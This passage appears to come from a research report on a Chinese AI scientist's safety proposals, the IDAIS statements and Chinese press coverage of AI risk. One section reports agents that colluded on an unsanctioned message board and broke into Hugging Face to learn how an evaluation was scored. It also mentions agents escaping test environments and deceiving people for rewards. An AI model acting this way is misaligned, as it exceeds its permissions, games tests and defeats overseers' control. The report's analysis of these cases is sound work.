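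At WAIC in July 2026, speakers debated an idea very similar to entity mapping. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, reports in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) that smaller sessions discussed whether agents should have legal status, including liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity cards from the factory until they go out of use. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi Jinping's speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that this shows concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad use the term.

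Commercial customers wanted traceability too. An executive of Yunji, which supplies robots to hotels, told Economic Information Daily (2026) that customers used to worry mainly about data leaks, but now ask why the AI made a decision and whether anyone can trace the cause when something goes wrong.

### The statements from Shanghai and London

The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and WAIC opened the next day. The events were separate but shared many guests. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell then appeared at WAIC's main forum, and Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary before the conference began. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names some signatories of the "Shanghai Consensus" that came out of the IDAIS meeting. Zhang isn't among them, but the list is incomplete. Neither his absence from it nor his co-founding of the series shows whether he signed.

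The statement demands that frontier developers give assurances of safety, that countries commit to verifiable red lines, and that funders invest in systems that are safe by design. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, but this time the signatories wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls.

At WAIC that week, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released a risk framework that sets such red lines, along with early warning signs, for self-replication, deception and collusion, among other things. A follow-up report tested 18 models against them. Zhang's ban on self-copying needs tests of this kind, but he has not described any.

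Zhang did attend the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants drafted and signed a statement there on the use of AI to attack others. They expected groups or individuals with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely.

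The signatories' main proposal on cyberattacks was a legal agreement that sets capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and its developer might have to delay wider access. During the delay, vetted defenders would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The signatories considered this especially important for open models, because nobody can recall one after release. Five months earlier, Zhang had welcomed a future of mostly open models. The two views are consistent if only the most dangerous models have to wait, but his own published remarks don't make that distinction.

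The signatories thought **biological misuse** was further off but approaching quickly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The signatories wanted developers of open models to research and adopt ways of removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that someone with a design for a pathogen would still have trouble obtaining the material to make it.

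They proposed tiered oversight here as well, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Authorities would get early access to models to test how much they help experts and non-experts do harm. These tests would give the tiers a measurable basis, which Zhang's 2024 scheme lacked.

The statement and Zhang's three measures are less than a month apart but barely overlap. Registration works on companies that want to stay within the law, but a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer to attack a hospital won't register the model or label its output. The London measures were written to deal with such people.

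### A red line the agents didn't need to cross

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

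Fang Yue, writing in the Economic Observer (2026), a Chinese business newspaper, grouped this incident with cases at Anthropic in which agents left their test environments and reached the real internet. In the same month, Wen Hui Bao reported from WAIC that Chinese and foreign scientists discussed agents that deceive people to obtain rewards and then apologise glibly when caught. The News International's *China’s AI agents are showing the same risks as US models* (2026) extends the concern to Chinese systems, though it relies on other people's research.

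The attack on Hugging Face strongly supports what Zhang said at Boao in 2025. OpenAI had set the agents a test, and they attacked another company's computers to get a good result. The red line he chose as his example would have helped little, because 1,200 agents were already running and could cooperate without copying themselves. The Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks is closer to the case, but it applies only when the harm is serious, and Zhang left it and two others out of his June 2024 text.

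Entity mapping would have worked as intended but would not have stopped the agents, since they all belonged to one company. To stop them, someone would have had to limit their permissions and notice the message board while they were using it. In its report from WAIC that July, Economic Information Daily listed permission controls, monitoring for unusual behaviour, real-time response, identification and audits as important supports for deploying agents.

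## How Chinese media reported the talks

Searches found no Chinese press report of anything Zhang said at WAIC, the BAAI conference or the Zhongguancun Forum, either in Xinhua, People's Daily, The Paper, Caixin and Science and Technology Daily or in any other outlet. The press did report his remarks at two other events, the China Development Forum in March 2024 and the Boao Forum.

The comparison below covers 16 press items from June 2023 to September 2026, counting a newspaper page as one item. The items came from searches, not a systematic sample, and articles that exist only on WeChat could easily be missing. Three of the 16 report Zhang's views. The other 13 show what editors chose to report from the same forums, or how they treated other people who gave similar warnings.

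### A name on the guest list

Synced is the English edition of a privately owned technology news company in Beijing. In its article on the 2023 BAAI conference, it named Altman, LeCun and Hinton in the headline and Zhang in a list of ten notable guests. It reported remarks by all six foreigners on that list but none by the four Chinese scientists. It covered safety at length, including Hinton's fear that superintelligent systems would become extremely good at deceiving people and Stuart Russell's statement that AI could destroy civilisation. Much of the rest was about BAAI's own new models.

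Chinese-language outlets seem to favour the same names that an English edition would lead with because its readers know them. Bit Wise (2024) observed in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with Altman, Bengio or Russell. In 2025, TMTPost, a private technology site, singled out Hinton among the more than 20 experts behind the Shanghai Consensus, which came out of the series that Zhang co-founded.

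Wen Hui Bao, which belongs to a newspaper group under Shanghai's Party committee, covered WAIC a month after the BAAI conference. The title of one forum there mentioned both the opportunities and the risks of general AI. Wen Hui Bao presented a shortage of computing power as the main problem and electricity use as the danger, reporting that a single game of Go by DeepMind's AlphaGo used as much electricity as a tonne of coal can generate. The same page included advice for start-up founders and a statement from LeCun opposing strict regulation, but did not mention Zhang.

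### Yicai and the ten per cent

On 25 March 2024, Yicai, a financial news outlet owned by the state-run Shanghai Media Group, published the earliest of the three reports that include Zhang's own views. It leads with his call at the China Development Forum for AI developers to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, and nearly all the rest is also about risk. But it doesn't mention loss of control or extinction, and it reports that Zhang called the risk from AI models "still manageable" for now.

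The organisers' summary of the same session lists six technical trends, three risks and five proposals. Yicai reported the risks but left out all the trends and every proposal except the one for research money. It didn't mention Zhang's calls for red lines and traceable robots, but it did report a figure he named, which the summary omits.

The summary also offers some evidence on why Zhang's remarks there don't mention extinction, although his notes from the same spring do. Andrew Forrest, executive chairman of the mining company Fortescue, told the session that AI was tied to human survival and that a superintelligent species would overtake people if nobody regulated it. The global chairman of PwC also mentioned existential risk. The organisers printed both comments, so Zhang probably didn't raise the subject, though they may have allowed foreign guests more latitude.

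In September 2026 Yicai again ran a headline about safety spending, this time on an interview with Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI, who thought the world was spending far too little on safety research. He also said that national interests should give way when human survival is at risk. He is easy to confuse with Zhang Ya-Qin because both worked for Microsoft in China, both take part in IDAIS, and in spring 2024 both talked about spending 10% on safety. In Bit Wise's translation, Zhang Hongjiang said he had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety, so perhaps the share for AI should be 10% or 15%.

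### WAIC 2024

Zhang gave his five measures in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. Wen Hui Bao had published a full page on governance that morning, too early to include his speech. The headlines called for development and governance together, and for immediate action. The text lists loss of control and "extreme risks" among the technical challenges. The reporter counted more than ten high-level forums on safety and governance at the conference, so Zhang's session competed with many others.

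On the same page, Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, recalls the 2023 statement that Zhang had signed. In the newspaper's version, hundreds of scientists wanted AI risk to be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. This version omits the word "extinction", which the original uses to describe the risk. Either Zhou or the reporter could have dropped it.

Later articles could have covered the talk, but they opened with other subjects. A closing commentary in Wen Hui Bao (2024) briefly mentioned hallucinations, forgery, privacy and copyright, then turned to developing countries that might fall behind. *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily, opened with China's influence on global governance and more than 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) of agreements. Gong's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC*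 (2024), in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, began with Premier Li Qiang's address.

The headlines mentioned "governance", but much of the governance they referred to concerned relations between countries. A year later, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) likewise opened its account of WAIC with the need for governments to coordinate.

Reports on the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum contained less about either kind of governance. Only one speaker in China Daily's account of the forum's AI programme called for regulation. China Daily (2025) also ran a piece on AI as a driver of growth, in which Kai-Fu Lee called 2025 the first year of large-scale use.

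### Two reports from Boao

The Global Times and its website, Huanqiu, published the other two reports of Zhang's views in the same week of March 2025. The Global Times is a tabloid owned by People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

Huanqiu covered the Boao panel on AI governance under a headline about advancing application and governance in balance, a phrase from the organisers' title for the panel. Its passage on Zhang starts with his praise for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open models, but four of the seven sentences concern safety. They include his warning that nobody can control the path an agent takes, which is a fear about loss of control, though the passage doesn't use that term.

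The Global Times interviewed Zhang separately. Chen's article, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访:10年后,机器人数量或将超过人类*, led with his forecast that robots may outnumber people in ten years. Zhang had made the forecast at an earlier event, and the reporter asked him to justify it. He said robots would become as common as phones and cost about the same, and that in a few decades each person might own ten, some of them virtual. He also predicted that people might work only two or three days a week within ten years, and that a person's IQ, added to a machine's, might be 1,200 instead of 120.

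The last of the interview's four parts is about risk. In it, Zhang said that "from now on" people should take AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons. But the dangers listed just before this are deepfakes, hallucinations and harmful content, so the comparison looks overblown. In his 2024 notes he had compared nuclear weapons to existential risk, which makes far more sense. The interview doesn't mention existential risk, or the ban on self-copying that he proposed at the same conference.

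When Chen asked for the biggest risk, Zhang named "AI isolation", meaning that countries might use geopolitics to split AI into separate systems. He said the technical risks "can be overcome". Only about a twentieth of the article deals with dangers from the technology itself, which is at least partly due to Zhang's own answer and not just the editing.

| Report | Leads with | Space for Zhang on safety | Loss of control | Existential risk |
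|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synced, June 2023 | Altman, LeCun and Hinton | None, listed as a guest | Yes, from Hinton | Yes, from Russell |
| Yicai, March 2024 | 10% for risk research | Nearly the whole report | No | No |
| Wen Hui Bao, 5 July 2024 | Development with governance | None, he spoke later that day | Yes, from Xue Lan | Only indirectly |
| Huanqiu, March 2025 | Balancing application and governance | Four of seven sentences on him | In substance | No |
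| Chen, March 2025 | Robots outnumbering people | About a twentieth | No | No |

### Channels outside the press

The best written record of Zhang's WAIC talk is two English sentences in a Concordia AI newsletter for foreign readers. They cover only his concerns and his five measures. Concordia AI also uploaded recordings of every speech at its forum to YouTube, which is blocked in mainland China. The recording of his talk should show whether he mentioned tracing robots to their owners.

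Tsinghua AIR's own website is less consistent. In 2023 the institute gave a panel called "Friend or Foe" a headline about confidence for entrepreneurs. It covered the IDAIS meetings very differently. In September 2024 it reposted Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which has Zhang's name in the headline and the whole Venice statement in Chinese and English. The statement says that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity, and it includes the demands for registration and proof of safety that Zhang had left out of his June text. The page has his photograph but no remarks by him. The report on the London meeting ran under a similar headline in May 2026, more than five weeks after it took place.

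Chinese readers could find the most serious warnings on the website of Zhang's institute, but mostly in collective statements. The main exception is his undated notes from spring 2024, where he discusses existential risk in his own words, but only after covering ChatGPT passing the Turing test and six trends in large models.

Little record remains of other speeches. For his June 2025 talk in Wuxi, Tsinghua AIR posted one sentence, with two different English titles and a link to WeChat. If that post disappears, the record of the speech may be lost. The think tank CCG distributed his November 2025 keynote under a Chinese title meaning "AI for good", which gives little indication that he had called the risk real.

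### Editors or the speaker?

Coverage may have been thin because editors prefer forecasts and stories about China's industrial prospects. The Global Times interview fits this explanation well, but Yicai's report doesn't, because it skipped six technical trends to lead with a budget for risk research. A budget expressed as a percentage of company spending is a natural story for a financial outlet, so editors' preferences may depend on their readers.

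Zhang may also give reporters little material on safety. In his June 2024 text, governance is the last of four main parts and takes up roughly 30% of the length. The introduction presents his governance proposals as a way to help bring AI into full use. A reporter who put industry first and safety last would be following Zhang's order. That explains the order of topics in the Global Times interview better than it explains how little of the interview covered technical dangers, though an interview depends on the questions and need not have the same proportions as a speech.

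Chinese editors will print the strongest warnings when someone makes them the main point. In July 2026 Guancha, a privately run Shanghai news site, reported a speech by Zeng Yi under a headline quoting him as saying that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed. Two weeks later Xinhua, the state news agency, repeated Xi Jinping's call for timely measures against loss of control, in a commentary that the army's news site also carried. Both items appeared after Zhang's main speeches, and Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" will have made it safer for others to use, though Wen Hui Bao was already printing it in 2024.

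This evidence favours the second explanation, but the occasion probably mattered as much as either, since reporters wrote about governance when the event was about governance. WAIC's theme in 2024 was "Governing AI for Good and for All", and Wen Hui Bao noted in its closing commentary that the six previous conferences had concentrated on development. At Boao, reporters covered Zhang's warnings about agents at a panel on governance, while an open-ended interview in the same week turned to robots. A proper test would need a full transcript and a press report of the same talk, and none of the 16 items comes with both.
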